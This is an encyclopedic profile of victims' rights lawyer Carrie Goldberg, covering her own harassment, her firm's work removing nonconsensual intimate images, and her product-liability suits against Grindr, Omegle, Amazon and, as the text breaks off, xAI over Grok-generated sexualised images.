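# Carrie Goldberg: victims' rights lawyer and founder of C.A. Goldberg PLLC

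## From law school to her own firm

Carrie Goldberg is an American lawyer who represents people targeted by stalkers, abusive former partners and blackmailers, often through phones, apps and websites. She founded her firm, C.A. Goldberg, PLLC, in Brooklyn in 2014. She first drew wide attention for her work against "revenge porn", the sharing of sexual images without the consent of the people in them. The Brooklyn Law School Library pointed its readers to a *New Yorker* profile in which Margaret Talbot called her "a new kind of privacy champion". Her firm's biography, *Carrie A. Goldberg, Esq*, instead leads with her suits against the dating app Grindr, the chat site Omegle and Amazon. Those suits rest on product liability, the law that holds makers and sellers responsible for harm caused by defective or unreasonably dangerous products. She has also sued New York City's Department of Education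 on behalf of students whose schools punished them after they reported sexual assaults. She told her own story in a 2019 book, *Nobody's Victim*.

None of this was her field until her mid-thirties.

### Early jobs

Goldberg grew up in Aberdeen, Washington, and graduated from Vassar College in 1999. Her first job was as a case manager at Selfhelp Community Services in Manhattan, where she helped survivors of Nazi persecution claim restitution and reparations. In Vice's *Carrie Goldberg Is Fighting Revenge Porn One Court Case at a Time*, she recalled that a 70-year-old survivor of Nazi experiments might suddenly qualify for a $2,000 cheque from Germany. She said the work got her interested in "the whole idea of putting dollar amounts to a person suffering". Civil courts do much the same when they award damages, so the remark fits her later career, though she made it after that career had begun.

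She spent about five years working with survivors and studied at Brooklyn Law School in the evenings. She probably graduated in 2007. Brooklyn Law School's *Brooklyn Law Notes* (2017) places her in that year's class, and *Carrie Goldberg* in the lawyers' directory Super Lawyers dates her New York licence to the same year. Vice and the Jewish Women's Archive's *Carrie Goldberg* give 2006, but the school is more likely to be right about its own graduates.

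As a new lawyer, she worked for two years at Housing Conservation Coordinators, where she represented low-income tenants facing eviction and learned to litigate. In 2009 she joined the Guardianship Project at the Vera Institute of Justice, a New York nonprofit that researches the justice system and runs trial programmes to improve it.

A court appoints a guardian when it finds that someone can no longer manage their own affairs. If no suitable relative or friend will serve, a New York court often appoints a private attorney, whose fees come from the client's assets. Vera Institute of Justice's *Guardianship Practice* (2011) reports that the poorest people are therefore the least likely to get a guardian, and that some spend years in nursing homes because they have no one to arrange their return home. Vera launched the project with the state court administration in 2005 to fill this gap, with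 lawyers, case managers and finance staff working as one team. Goldberg made medical decisions for clients, often at the end of life, and challenged hospitals that disregarded patients' wishes.

Sources give different titles for her job there. The firm, the Jewish Women's Archive and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Carrie Goldberg* all give "associate director of legal services". Some profiles drop "associate", and the Vera Institute of Justice's own newsletter, *The Guardian Reporter* (2014), lists her as "special counsel" in a notice of a talk she gave in November 2013. "Associate director" has the most support. "Special counsel" could be a post she took late in her time there, or just a loose description.

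### The harassment of 2013

In early 2013, after an amicable divorce, Goldberg had a short relationship with a man whose behaviour soon frightened her. Her own account is the main source for what happened when she ended it. She told Williams (2019), in *Troll-fighter Carrie Goldberg*, that he sent hundreds of texts and emails, many threatening violence, and made clear he meant to spend his life destroying hers. He emailed her intimate pictures of herself and wrote that he had blind-copied her professional contacts. She told Ms. (2019) that these contacts were judges and colleagues, and that he also hacked her work computer and tried to break into her apartment. According to Michigan Public's *This Isn't Speech* (2019), he also spread lies about her to friends, relatives and co-workers on Facebook, and the images included a video made without her consent.

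He also used the legal system. Her book describes frivolous litigation, and she told Williams that he filed false police reports accusing her of corrupt dealings with judges. Judges were a shrewd choice of target because, as a guardianship lawyer, she appeared every week before the ones who received, or might have received, those emails. She moved out of her apartment, worked from a different location and left her dog with her former husband because she no longer felt safe walking it in the neighbourhood.

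Part of this is usually called revenge porn. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who led the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a nonprofit that campaigns on the issue, told Gomulka in *From Revenge Porn To Trolls, Victims' Rights Lawyer Talks 'Modern Ways' People* that many advocates prefer "nonconsensual pornography", meaning sexual images shared without the consent of the person shown. The broader term is more accurate because revenge is only one motive. In August 2014, for example, a hacker put stolen nude photographs of about 100 celebrities on a public website, which need not have involved a jilted partner. The term also covers pictures that someone willingly took or sent to one person but did not agree to share with anyone else.

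Sexual privacy means a person's control over who sees or knows about their body and sexual life. In 2016, WBUR's *Standing Up For Victims Of Revenge Porn* introduced Goldberg as a leader in the "new field" of sexual privacy. When she had looked for help in 2013, she found that the field hardly existed.

### What she could and could not get

She tried the police first. They told her that they could do nothing immediately and that she should go to family court.

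A New York family court can issue an order of protection without waiting for an arrest or a prosecution. The order, which Goldberg and her interviewers often call a "restraining order", forbids a named person to contact, threaten or approach another. Goldberg asked for the usual order to keep away from her, and for a ban on posting the images and writing to other people about her. The judge told her that she had a First Amendment problem, because the constitutional guarantee of free speech protected the man's right to post the images and write to people about her.

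Goldberg has told this story many times as an example of a court getting it badly wrong. The judge's hesitation has some basis, because American courts are very reluctant to forbid publication in advance, and an order about what a man may tell third parties comes closer to that than an order to stay away from a woman's home. Goldberg's account gives only the judge's conclusion, so it is impossible to tell whether this was the reasoning. In the Michigan Public interview, she answered that threats and impersonation are conduct and "this isn't speech". That argument is stronger for the threats than for the pictures, since sending someone a picture is at least a form of communication. Legislators faced the same difficulty when they wrote laws on the subject.

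She eventually got a final order of protection. By her account, he pleaded guilty in the criminal case and the charges against her were dropped. The legal fees cost her thousands of dollars. She had still not found the lawyer she wanted, one who understood domestic violence, criminal law, copyright and social media, and she told Ms. that "no such attorney existed."

New York convicted Goldberg's harasser even though the state had no law against sharing a sexual image without consent in 2013 and 2014. It passed one in 2019. Goldberg explained to Vice that prosecutors used older laws against the other abuse that usually comes with the images, such as harassing messages or impersonation. Her own harasser had written to her hundreds of times. A man who only posted the pictures was much harder to prosecute.

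In a New York case from around the time she opened her firm, a man had put naked images of his former girlfriend on Twitter and sent them to her sister and her employer. *Cyber Rights* (Pardes, 2014), a profile for Vassar's alumni magazine, discusses the three charges against him, all of which the judge dismissed.

| Charge | What it required | Why it failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harassment | Sending the material to the victim | He sent it to other people |
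| Dissemination of unlawful surveillance | Images obtained illegally | She had sent him the images herself |
| Public display of offensive sexual material | A public display | The judge considered Twitter "a subscription service" |

The third ruling looks strange, because anyone could join Twitter for free. The first two are harder to fault as interpretations of the offences. The woman's complaint was that she had never agreed to the sharing, but none of the three charges depended on whether she had. The judge called the man's behaviour "reprehensible" but could do no more. Goldberg saw the case as a good illustration of the need for a law "that addresses the exact problem". Thirteen states had revenge porn laws by then, most of them very new, and bills were pending in 22 others.

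The remaining obstacle was the websites. The images in Goldberg's own case seem to have travelled mainly by email, so this obstacle mattered less to her than it would to her clients. For someone whose pictures are on a public site, it can be the biggest one. Victims can sue the person who posted the pictures, but offenders, as Goldberg told Vice, "don't usually have money", while the site may have money and can take the pictures down.

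The difficulty is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that generally shields online services from liability for what their users post. Suppose a man uploads a photograph of a woman, the site refuses to remove it, and she sues the site for invading her privacy. Her claim depends on treating the site as the photograph's publisher, which Section 230 forbids when a user supplied it. The site therefore files a motion to dismiss, which argues that the claim fails in law and asks the court to end the case before either side gathers evidence. The site will usually win, and having told it about the photograph beforehand generally doesn't change the outcome. Franks told Gomulka that internet companies "have no legal obligation to do anything outside of very rare cases".

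Goldberg believes that Congress wrote the law to protect small companies and online bulletin boards from defamation suits, and that courts then stretched it into blanket immunity for some of the largest businesses in the world. Few people dispute that those rulings are broad, but there is strong disagreement about whether they are a mistake.

Copyright was on her list of things a lawyer should know because Section 230 doesn't block copyright claims. The person who takes a photograph normally owns the copyright, so a woman who took her own picture can demand its removal under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the federal law on taking down copied material. If her boyfriend took it, he probably owns the copyright and she can't use this method. Copyright is an awkward tool in any case, since it treats a violation of someone's privacy as the copying of their work.

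### Opening the firm

Two months after she got her final order, Goldberg quit her job. Pardes writes that Goldberg left Vera in 2013; she was still giving talks for the project that November, so she must have left near the end of the year. She opened her firm in 2014. "I became the lawyer I needed," she told Ms., and she has repeated versions of the line since.

Goldberg started with $3,000, which Vice reported came from unused vacation days. At first she sat alone in a tiny office, looking at a phone. She gave Pardes a less heroic account of her nerve than she gave in later interviews, crediting a group of Vassar friends in Brooklyn: "They make me feel protected."

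The Pardes profile is also the best source on Goldberg's early work, because it dates from the firm's first year, before it had famous cases. She was taking on online defamation and invasions of intimate privacy, sometimes without charging, and her practice was one of the first in the country to concentrate on them. She also wrote about the subject often. The firm's blog, *The Latest from CAG*, had entries that autumn on consent in sex tapes and on whether a prenuptial agreement should have a revenge porn clause.

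Revenge porn was her main concern. The typical client she described had sent a picture, often a selfie, to a boyfriend she trusted, and he had posted it after they broke up. Some sites that hosted such pictures were run by services that charged exorbitant fees to remove them. Goldberg said about half of cases also involved doxxing, the publication of private information such as the victim's city, email address, phone number or links to her social media profiles. Doxxing caused much of the harm. If the post gave her name, an employer who searched for her would find the pictures. Strangers who had seen them also began to call and write to her.

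It also made the original offender harder to pursue. Goldberg explained that harassment "requires a course of conduct and repeated action", but he might have posted only once, with strangers continuing the harassment. On her blog she compared him to a man who serves up his former girlfriend on a platter, "invites the Internet over for dinner, and leaves out the back door".

Other early clients came to her over sexual assault and blackmail. Some wanted the offender in jail, but she told Vice that clients often wanted something simpler: "I want him to stop. I want him to leave me alone."

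## Stopping abusers and suing schools, police and publishers

Goldberg advises people under attack to start with steps they can take without a lawyer and to leave a lawsuit until last. She tells them to keep the evidence, although many want to delete it at once. In her Ms. interview, she said they should report the abuse to the website, then go to the police. Students can also go to their school's Title IX coordinator, who handles complaints of sexual misconduct. If that fails, a lawyer can send stronger removal demands, ask for an order of protection, press the police or prosecutors to act, and finally sue. The order can change, and someone who expects a stranger at the door that night should call the police before reporting the abuse to the website.

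### Saving the evidence and removing the images

Saving evidence comes first because removal destroys it. After a site deletes a post, the victim may have no other proof of what it showed or which account it came from. A screenshot with the web address, date and username takes seconds. (If the person shown is under 18, copying the image can itself be a crime, so it is safer to write down the address and give it to the police.)

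A screenshot is easy to fake and rarely proves who typed the message. Records from the website or email provider are better evidence because they can link a message to a particular internet connection. Companies generally release these records only under a warrant, subpoena or court order, and may not keep them for long.

Reporting a picture to the site is free and can get it removed within hours if the site bans such pictures, but reporting was useless against sites that existed to humiliate people. In *What Carrie Goldberg Has Learned from Suing Big Tech*, Goldberg told Hendrix (2026) that when she opened her firm, visitors could search these sites by name and state. A Google search for a victim's name could return pages of links to these sites. She represented most people for free that year while she learned how to remove their pictures.

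Copyright notices were one of her early tools. Even a hostile site has some reason to obey one, since ignoring it can expose the site to a copyright suit. But the notices don't help when the abuser took the picture. A lawyer can also ask search engines to drop the links, which leaves the picture online but makes it much harder for an employer to find. A cease-and-desist letter to the person who posted the picture is cheap too, though it has no legal force of its own and may provoke him.

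Her firm, C. A. Goldberg, says it has removed more than 30,000 sexual images and videos from the internet. The firm's count doesn't show how many were copies of the same picture or how many later reappeared. Many images can remain online even after a large removal effort. The celebrity Paris Hilton (2026), in *Taking down my deepfakes isn't enough*, writes that she found more than 105,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of herself, meaning realistic images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI. She writes that more than 74,000 have come down, which leaves about three in ten online. She had far more money and help than most victims have, including help from Loti, a company that sells a removal service and employs her as an advocate.

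### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires

For most of Goldberg's career, no federal law required a site to remove a sexual image solely because the person in it hadn't consented to its publication. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, requires sites to remove such images and makes publishing them a federal crime. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) says the criminal part took effect immediately and covers both real pictures and deepfakes, though only in certain circumstances. Every state already had some law on the subject, but many of those laws didn't cover images made with AI, according to *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the National Association of Attorneys General.

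Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a way to request removal. The request must be in writing and include:

- a signature;
- enough information for the platform to find the image;
- a short statement that the person believes the image is nonconsensual;
- contact details.

The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image, and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove any identical copies it knows about. This applies no matter who took the photograph, so a woman can now seek removal of one her boyfriend took, which copyright law gave her no way to do.

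The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces these rules. The FTC (2026) sent reminders to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, before the deadline and opened a website for complaints when it arrived. *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (FTC, 2026) advises anyone still waiting after 48 hours to complain there. The FTC has also warned 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn pictures of clothed people into nudes. These companies appeared to have no removal process, and each violation could cost them up to $53,088.

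The TAKE IT DOWN Act has large gaps. Its removal rules don't cover email, so they wouldn't have helped with the pictures that Goldberg's former partner sent. Victims also can't use the Act to sue a platform that ignores them. The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) explains that Congress treated a failure to comply as an unfair or deceptive business practice, leaving enforcement to the FTC, rather than narrowing Section 230 directly.

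That is the main complaint in the firm's unsigned guide, *Everything You Need to Know About the TAKE IT DOWN Act*. The firm welcomes the Act as "a long overdue win" but doubts that the FTC, after budget cuts, can enforce it well. It also warns that when a deepfake puts one woman's face on another's body, the Act may not protect the woman whose body appears, because it protects identifiable people and she may not be identifiable.

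Other critics think the Act is too strong. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that the removal rules may reach more material than the criminal ones. A platform has two days to work out whether a picture is covered and whether the person in it agreed to its publication. Deleting it is the safe choice, because leaving it up risks a penalty and the Act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith. Unlike copyright law, the Act doesn't give the person who posted the material a formal way to object or penalise knowingly false claims. Both sets of critics could be right, since sites that want to comply may delete too much and those that don't care may delete nothing.

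### Orders of protection and the police

A man who posts a picture of a victim can continue his abuse after it is removed. An order of protection might stop him, and a judge can quickly grant a temporary one after hearing only the victim's side. Violating the order is a crime, and often an easier one to prove than stalking.

A court order against an abuser is little use if the victim doesn't know who he is or if he isn't afraid of arrest. It may also not cover the worst of the abuse, as Goldberg's own order didn't cover the pictures. She told Hendrix she remembered thinking, "He can continue to harass me."

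The police can get company records and arrest people, but they often do neither. The Columbian's *I want her to worry about who's waiting on the corner* (2024) includes a *Chicago Tribune* analysis of electronic harassment and cyberstalking complaints in Chicago. In 2023, people made 824 such complaints about relatives or partners, and nine led to an arrest. Some complaints may not have described a crime, but an arrest rate of 1% is still very low. One woman in the article said officers told her it would be hard to prove that her former boyfriend had written the posts about her. He readily admitted to the newspaper that he had, and said the police had never contacted him about his accounts.

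C. A. Goldberg presses the police and prosecutors on its clients' behalf, and says this work has led to arrests, including those of Ryan Lin and Juan Thompson. Thompson's victim was Francesca Rossi, a Brooklyn social worker who had ended their relationship. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Juan Thompson Sentenced in Manhattan Federal Court to 60 Months in Prison* (2017), someone using an internet address linked to Thompson sent Rossi's employer false accusations about her in July 2016. In October, someone used his home connection to falsely report that she had child pornography. C. A. Goldberg's *Juan Thompson Pleads Guilty* says the abuse began with revenge porn.

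Fox News' *Cyberstalk victim says she feared tormentor would kill her* reported that Rossi's local precinct closed her harassment case that October. Other New York officers kept investigating her because anonymous tipsters accused her of running guns and planning to shoot up a police station. She told anyone who would listen that Thompson was responsible. "They said they couldn't help me until it got worse," she recalled.

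In early 2017, Thompson made at least 12 hoax threats against Jewish community centres and other organisations. He made some in Rossi's name and others in his own, so that he could accuse her of framing him. The FBI arrested him on 3 March. He pleaded guilty in June, and in December a judge sentenced him to 60 months in prison and three years of supervised release. Newsday (2017) reported that Rossi told the judge she still wasn't convinced he wouldn't try to kill her.

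The case is weaker evidence for the firm's method than its biography suggests. The FBI was already slowly looking into Rossi's complaint in 2016, and pressure from a lawyer may have helped keep the investigation going. But Thompson stayed free until he threatened institutions, at a time when more than 150 bomb threats against Jewish targets had made national news. A lawyer with organised evidence can probably speed up an arrest once investigators are interested, but it's less clear that she can get their attention in the first place.

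Goldberg also can't control what prosecutors do later. She represented Lucia Evans, whose account of a sexual assault by the film producer Harvey Weinstein helped persuade the Manhattan district attorney to charge him in 2018. Prosecutors dropped the part of the case that concerned Evans that October, after learning that a detective hadn't told them about a witness whose account conflicted with hers. Goldberg sharply criticised the decision, but a complainant isn't a party to a criminal case and has no right to stop prosecutors from dropping a charge. Weinstein's 2020 trial relied on other women's evidence and ended in a 23-year sentence. New York's highest court overturned that conviction in 2024, and a second jury convicted him on one charge in 2025.

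### Deciding whether to sue

A client who sues decides whom to accuse and whether to settle. Since 2022, a federal law has let people sue whoever disclosed their intimate images without consent. In January 2026, the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue those responsible for sexual deepfakes. In mid-November, Hilton was still urging the House to pass it.

Winning damages against an abuser who has no money achieves little, and the case may keep him in the client's life for years. An institution that made the harm worse can usually pay, but it also has better lawyers and, if it's part of government, special legal protections.

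### Michelle Hadley and the Anaheim police

Michelle Hadley was an MBA student in California whose former fiancé, Ian Diaz, worked for the US Marshals Service. He had since married a woman named Angela, who obtained a temporary restraining order against Hadley. Courthouse News reports that in June 2016, Ian Diaz began placing Craigslist ads that invited men to act out a "rape fantasy" with Angela at the couple's home in Anaheim. He made it look as if Hadley had posted them. The couple showed officers emails that seemed to come from Hadley and asked them to arrest her.

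Between 18 and 22 June, the police served warrants on Craigslist and Microsoft and found that the posts came from devices at the Diaz home. They arrested Hadley on 24 June anyway, after Angela reported that a man who answered an ad had attacked her. Security footage of the property showed nobody arriving that day. The police later arrested Hadley again, according to C. A. Goldberg, and she faced a dozen felony charges and a possible life sentence. She spent 88 days in jail.

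The authorities charged Angela Diaz on 6 January 2017 and exonerated Hadley three days later. Angela, who had also faked a pregnancy and forged doctors' notes, pleaded guilty that October and received five years in prison. Federal agents arrested Ian Diaz in 2021, and a jury convicted him of cyberstalking in 2023.

Hadley sued the city and its police department under Section 1983, the federal law that lets people sue local officials for violating their constitutional rights. Goldberg worked on the case with another firm, McLetchie Law. They had to get past three obstacles:

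- **Qualified immunity.** Officers don't have to pay damages unless they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established.
- **The *Monell* rule.** A city isn't liable just because it employs an officer who broke the law. The claimant must show that the city's own policy, custom or lack of training caused the violation. Hadley's lawyers argued that Anaheim had no sound procedures or training for handling digital evidence.
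- **The *Smiddy* presumption.** Federal courts in California presume that a prosecutor who files charges used independent judgment, which can free the police from liability for everything that happens afterwards. A claimant can rebut this by showing, for example, that officers misled the prosecutor. If Hadley had failed here, she could have lost her claim for any time in jail after prosecutors charged her.

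The city asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the important facts aren't in dispute. On 18 September 2020, Judge David Carter denied the request on the main claims. According to Courthouse News, he said any "reasonably competent investigator" would have reviewed the evidence and found no probable cause, or reasonable grounds, for an arrest. He ruled for the city on Hadley's claims of excessive force, assault and battery.

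The firm has oversold this ruling a little. The judge found factual disputes for a jury to decide, but the firm's biography states that Goldberg "succeeded in summary judgment on Monell Liability", which could suggest that he held Anaheim liable. The firm also says the ruling set a precedent for victims of continuing domestic abuse to bring in incidents that would otherwise be too old. It says the same about suing people who get someone arrested by lying to the police, since the judge let such a claim proceed. Other lawyers can cite the decision on both points, but a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

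It was still a major victory for Hadley, because the city now faced a trial in which a jury would hear how its officers had traced the posts to her accusers' home and then arrested her. The city council approved a settlement on 27 April 2021. The $1.795 million figure comes from C. A. Goldberg, and Courthouse News reported no amount. The International Business Times headline *California Woman Jailed For Fake Rape Case Wins Lawsuit* is misleading, because Hadley settled with the city and four officers before any trial.

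Hadley's case also shows that a false accuser can take the earlier steps. Angela Diaz had saved emails, obtained a restraining order and pressed the police to make an arrest, much as a real victim would, but records from Craigslist and Microsoft showed that she was not a victim.

### Students and their schools

Title IX is the US law against sex discrimination in federally funded education. A school can violate it by mishandling a sexual assault, but to win damages, a student must show that the school knew about the assault and responded with "deliberate indifference". This is a high standard, and a slow or clumsy response usually doesn't meet it.

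In *L.W. v. City of New York*, a mother sued the city, its Department of Education and Carmen Fariña, then the schools chancellor, on behalf of her daughter, K.M. Goldberg's firm lists the case among its cases for children whose schools unfairly punished them for reporting abuse. Punishment can strengthen a Title IX claim, because a school that sends a girl home for her report can hardly deny that it knew about it, and it has taken away the education that the law protects. The firm doesn't give an outcome or an amount for the case, so the case doesn't show how well such claims succeed. Goldberg has also criticised the department for failing to protect and care for Black girls who reported sexual assaults at school.

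Families can add state-law claims such as negligence, but New York normally requires notice of a claim against a city within 90 days. A teenager who has just been raped can easily miss that deadline. In another case, the firm persuaded a court to extend it.

A cheaper option is a complaint to the federal Education Department's Office for Civil Rights, which can push a school to change its practices but doesn't award the student damages. The firm has filed six, and all led to investigations. That is a good record, although an investigation doesn't mean the office has found a violation.

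The option is much less useful now. C. A. Goldberg's *CAG in the News January 2026* (2026) summarises an Associated Press report that the office has lost half its staff and has a backlog of more than 25,000 cases. The office used to open dozens of sexual violence investigations a year and now opens fewer than ten. "It almost feels like you're up against the void," said Katie McKay, a lawyer at the firm.

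### Emma Cline, Katie Hill and the press

Goldberg sometimes also represents clients who are facing lawsuits. The novelist Emma Cline's former boyfriend accused her of plagiarism, and his lawyers sent a letter that included naked pictures of her and detailed claims about her sexual history. As Goldberg saw it, Cline had to settle or let the material become public in court papers. She called the tactic "inappropriate and ludicrous". It is hard to counter because the law broadly protects what people put in court filings. Cline fought the case, and the court later dismissed the plagiarism claims.

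In 2019 the conservative site RedState and the *Daily Mail* published naked photographs of Katie Hill, then a Democratic member of Congress from California. She sued both publishers, a journalist who had obtained the pictures, and her former husband, whom she accused of leaking them.

The publishers used California's anti-SLAPP law ("SLAPP" stands for "strategic lawsuit against public participation"). Such laws let defendants quickly end suits aimed at protected speech. The defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech on a public issue. The claimant must then produce enough evidence to show she would probably win. This is harder than surviving an ordinary motion to dismiss, where the judge assumes her allegations are true. She usually has to produce this evidence before she can demand documents or question witnesses. If she fails, she pays the defendant's legal fees.

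The judge dismissed Hill's claims against the publishers and ordered her to pay their fees. Goldberg's biography mentions that she "defended against 4 Anti-SLAPP motions" for Hill but leaves out this result.

Goldberg had argued that the pictures were gratuitous because the publishers could have reported the same facts in words or with other images. But the publishers had a serious free-speech argument. The photographs were relevant to Hill's relationship with a campaign worker, her alleged drug use and a tattoo that resembled a white supremacist symbol. Voters had reason to care about these things, and a photograph is better evidence than a newspaper's description of one. If judges could decide that a description was enough, politicians could sue over many embarrassing but important pictures.

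Goldberg's argument is stronger for the nudity itself, since a newspaper can crop or obscure a photograph and still prove its point. But a judge who accepted that argument would be editing the newspaper, which American courts are very reluctant to do. The TAKE IT DOWN Act probably wouldn't have helped Hill either. Its criminal provisions exempt matters of public concern, and its removal rules don't apply to sites that mainly publish their own material.

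## Suing technology companies

The *Daily Mail* chose to print the pictures of Katie Hill, so it had to defend them as free speech. A company that only carries what its users post can usually rely on Section 230 instead. Goldberg tries to get around that defence by suing for product liability. She argues that the company caused the injury by designing a dangerous product, failing to warn people about it or selling it carelessly, whatever a user may have written. Her firm claims to have brought such cases against technology companies for longer than any other American law firm.

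### What the claim has to prove

In New York, a product has a design defect if it isn't reasonably safe. Baldocchi (2026) explains in *Defective by Design?* that a jury weighs the product's usefulness against its danger, and that the claimant must also show that the design was a substantial factor in causing her injury. Lawyers usually describe a safer design that the company could have used. A company can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger, or for ordinary negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care.

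To get past Section 230, the claimant has to show that the company broke a duty it owed as a maker or seller rather than as a publisher. One way to tell is to ask what the company would have had to change. *Lemmon v. Snap*, a case Goldberg didn't bring, is the usual example. Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video, and some young people believed the app would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour. In 2017, three young men died in a crash shortly after one of them used the filter at more than 120. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let the parents of two of them sue. Snap could have removed the filter without reading or deleting any messages.

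If the parents had instead complained that Snapchat showed their sons videos of other people speeding, the claim would probably have failed, even if the lawyers had called it "negligent design", because Snap could have prevented that only by hiding users' videos.

Claims can fail for other reasons. Product liability law developed around physical goods, and companies often argue that it doesn't cover apps because they are services. A criminal usually inflicts the injury, so the company can also argue that he caused the harm.

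### Herrick v. Grindr

In October 2016, Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend began impersonating him on Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay men. The fake profiles invited men to Herrick's home and workplace in New York for sex, and some told them to treat any resistance as part of a rape fantasy. More than 1,000 men came. Herrick went to the police and got an order of protection, but the visits continued. He and others complained to Grindr about 100 times and received only automatic replies.

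Goldberg sued Grindr on Herrick's behalf in January 2017. A state judge ordered the company to stop the impersonation, but Grindr moved the case to federal court, where the judge declined to extend the order. Goldberg argued that Grindr had released an app that directs strangers to a person's location without an effective way to exclude abusive users. Herrick said that Scruff, a smaller rival, had quickly removed similar profiles and blocked the man who made them.

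The federal judge dismissed the case in January 2018, and the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, upheld the dismissal in March 2019. The judges reasoned that better safety features would have helped Herrick only by making it harder to post fake profiles or easier to remove them. Deciding what to post and remove is a publisher's job, so Section 230 applied. The claim that Grindr should have warned users also failed. A warning would have done little for Herrick, who had closed his account about a year before the impersonation began.

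The result is harsh, because Grindr knew what was happening and could have tried to block one man, but the judges had little freedom to create an exception. The Second Circuit decided the case by summary order, which doesn't bind later courts, although many have cited it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October.

### A.M. v. Omegle

The facts were more favorable to Goldberg in her case against Omegle. The website randomly paired strangers for text or video chats without checking their ages. In 2014 it paired an 11-year-old girl, whom the court papers call A.M., with a man in his late thirties. He coerced her into sending him sexual images for about three years and made her return to Omegle to find other girls for him.

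In 2021, Goldberg sued Omegle in federal court in Oregon for matching a child with an adult, not for failing to read the man's messages. In July 2022, Judge Michael Mosman refused to dismiss the design and warning claims. He reasoned that Omegle could have met its duty by not matching minors with adults, and that it made the match before either person had sent the other anything.

Omegle settled in November 2023, so no jury decided whether the site was defective and no appeals court reviewed Mosman's reasoning. Goldberg said closing the site was a term of the settlement. Its founder, Leif K-Brooks, announced the closure in a long letter that defended Omegle and blamed the cost and stress of fighting misuse. He later added a line thanking A.M. for showing him how people had been harmed. A trial probably wouldn't have closed the site, because a jury could have awarded A.M. money but couldn't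 have ordered a closure.

### Doe v. Grindr

The firm then made a similar argument against Grindr on behalf of a Canadian boy. He was 15 when he joined the app in 2019 and said he was an adult. Over four days it matched him with four men, and each of them raped him. Canadian courts convicted three of the men.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of his case in February 2025. It held that a duty to keep adults and minors apart would require Grindr to monitor and block what its users sent each other, whereas Snap could have fixed its speed filter without doing so. The boy also relied on Grindr's statement that it kept the app safe and secure, but the judges treated this as a description of how it moderated content rather than a specific promise. Section 230's exception for some sex trafficking claims didn't help him because he hadn't shown that Grindr knowingly took part in or profited from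 trafficking.

This is difficult to reconcile with the Omegle ruling. The services do differ, since Grindr's users choose whom to message from the profiles they see, while Omegle paired users itself. But an age check at sign-up might have kept the boy out before he had posted anything, and it isn't obvious why that counts as monitoring content. Mosman's court has to follow the Ninth Circuit, so someone in A.M.'s position would have a harder time there today.

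### Scott v. Amazon

Section 230 protects Amazon much less because Amazon is a retailer. Since February 2022, C.A. Goldberg (2026) has brought ten suits against the company on behalf of the families of 28 people who died by suicide after buying a poisonous chemical from it. *Scott v. Amazon* concerns four of them, aged 17 to 27, who bought the chemical in 2020.

The families say that Amazon knew why some customers wanted the chemical, and that its recommendation software suggested other products that could assist a suicide. Their claim about the sale doesn't depend on anything users posted. The firm also accuses Amazon of deleting warnings. If those were customer reviews, that claim is closer to one about publishing.

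Amazon relied mainly on an old rule about suicide. American courts long treated suicide as a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the legal link between a defendant's conduct and the harm, so the defendant isn't liable. The theory was that the person who died had made an independent choice. Two trial judges in Washington state let the families' lawsuits continue, but the state's Court of Appeals reversed them on this ground in 2024.

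Goldberg and her partner Naomi Leeds argued the case before the Washington Supreme Court on 9 September 2025. On 19 February 2026, all nine justices sided with the families, holding that suicide doesn't automatically bar a claim under the state's product liability law. According to Courthouse News Service (2026), they also held that a seller must take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm, and that a buyer's misuse of the product doesn't remove this duty.

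The justices did not find that Amazon had been negligent. They were reviewing a motion to dismiss, so they took the families' allegations as true, and Justice Helen Whitener wrote for the majority that the court couldn't rule out "beyond a reasonable doubt" that Amazon's sales practices had caused the deaths. Claimants can easily pass that test. A jury would still have to decide whether the suicides were foreseeable, whether Amazon failed to take reasonable care and whether that failure caused each death. Amazon could argue that the four people would have found another way. Suicide researchers have often found that people who lose access to one method don't simply switch to another, which weakens this argument, but the families must still prove their case for each person.

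Much will depend on what Amazon knew. It argued that it didn't know the teenagers were likely to use the chemical for suicide. EPIC's *Washington Supreme Court Allows "Suicide Kit" Lawsuit Against Amazon to Proceed* (2026) describes the privacy group's brief supporting the families, which argued that a company that collects so much data about its customers can predict how they are likely to use its products. The data alone don't prove that anyone at Amazon noticed the pattern, but to prove negligence, the families may need to show only that Amazon should have noticed it.

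In a separate concurrence, Justice Steven Gonzalez went further than the majority. He wrote that it is at least negligent to sell a dangerous product knowing that vulnerable people use it this way, without taking reasonable steps to prevent it. His conclusion depended on the allegations being true. Goldberg said his opinion recognised what her clients had argued for five years.

Amazon said it disagreed with the ruling. The company had limited sales to business customers in late 2022 and tightened its rules again in November 2025, both after the four deaths. The decision covers only Washington law, but Amazon is based in Seattle, so families from elsewhere can often sue there. The Ninth Circuit had delayed a similar case until the state court ruled.

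### St. Clair v. xAI

On 15 January 2026, Goldberg sued Elon Musk's company xAI in a New York state court on behalf of Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children. xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that people on Musk's social network X could ask to edit a photograph in a public post. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress women. Nolan (2026), in *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk's ex...*, cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

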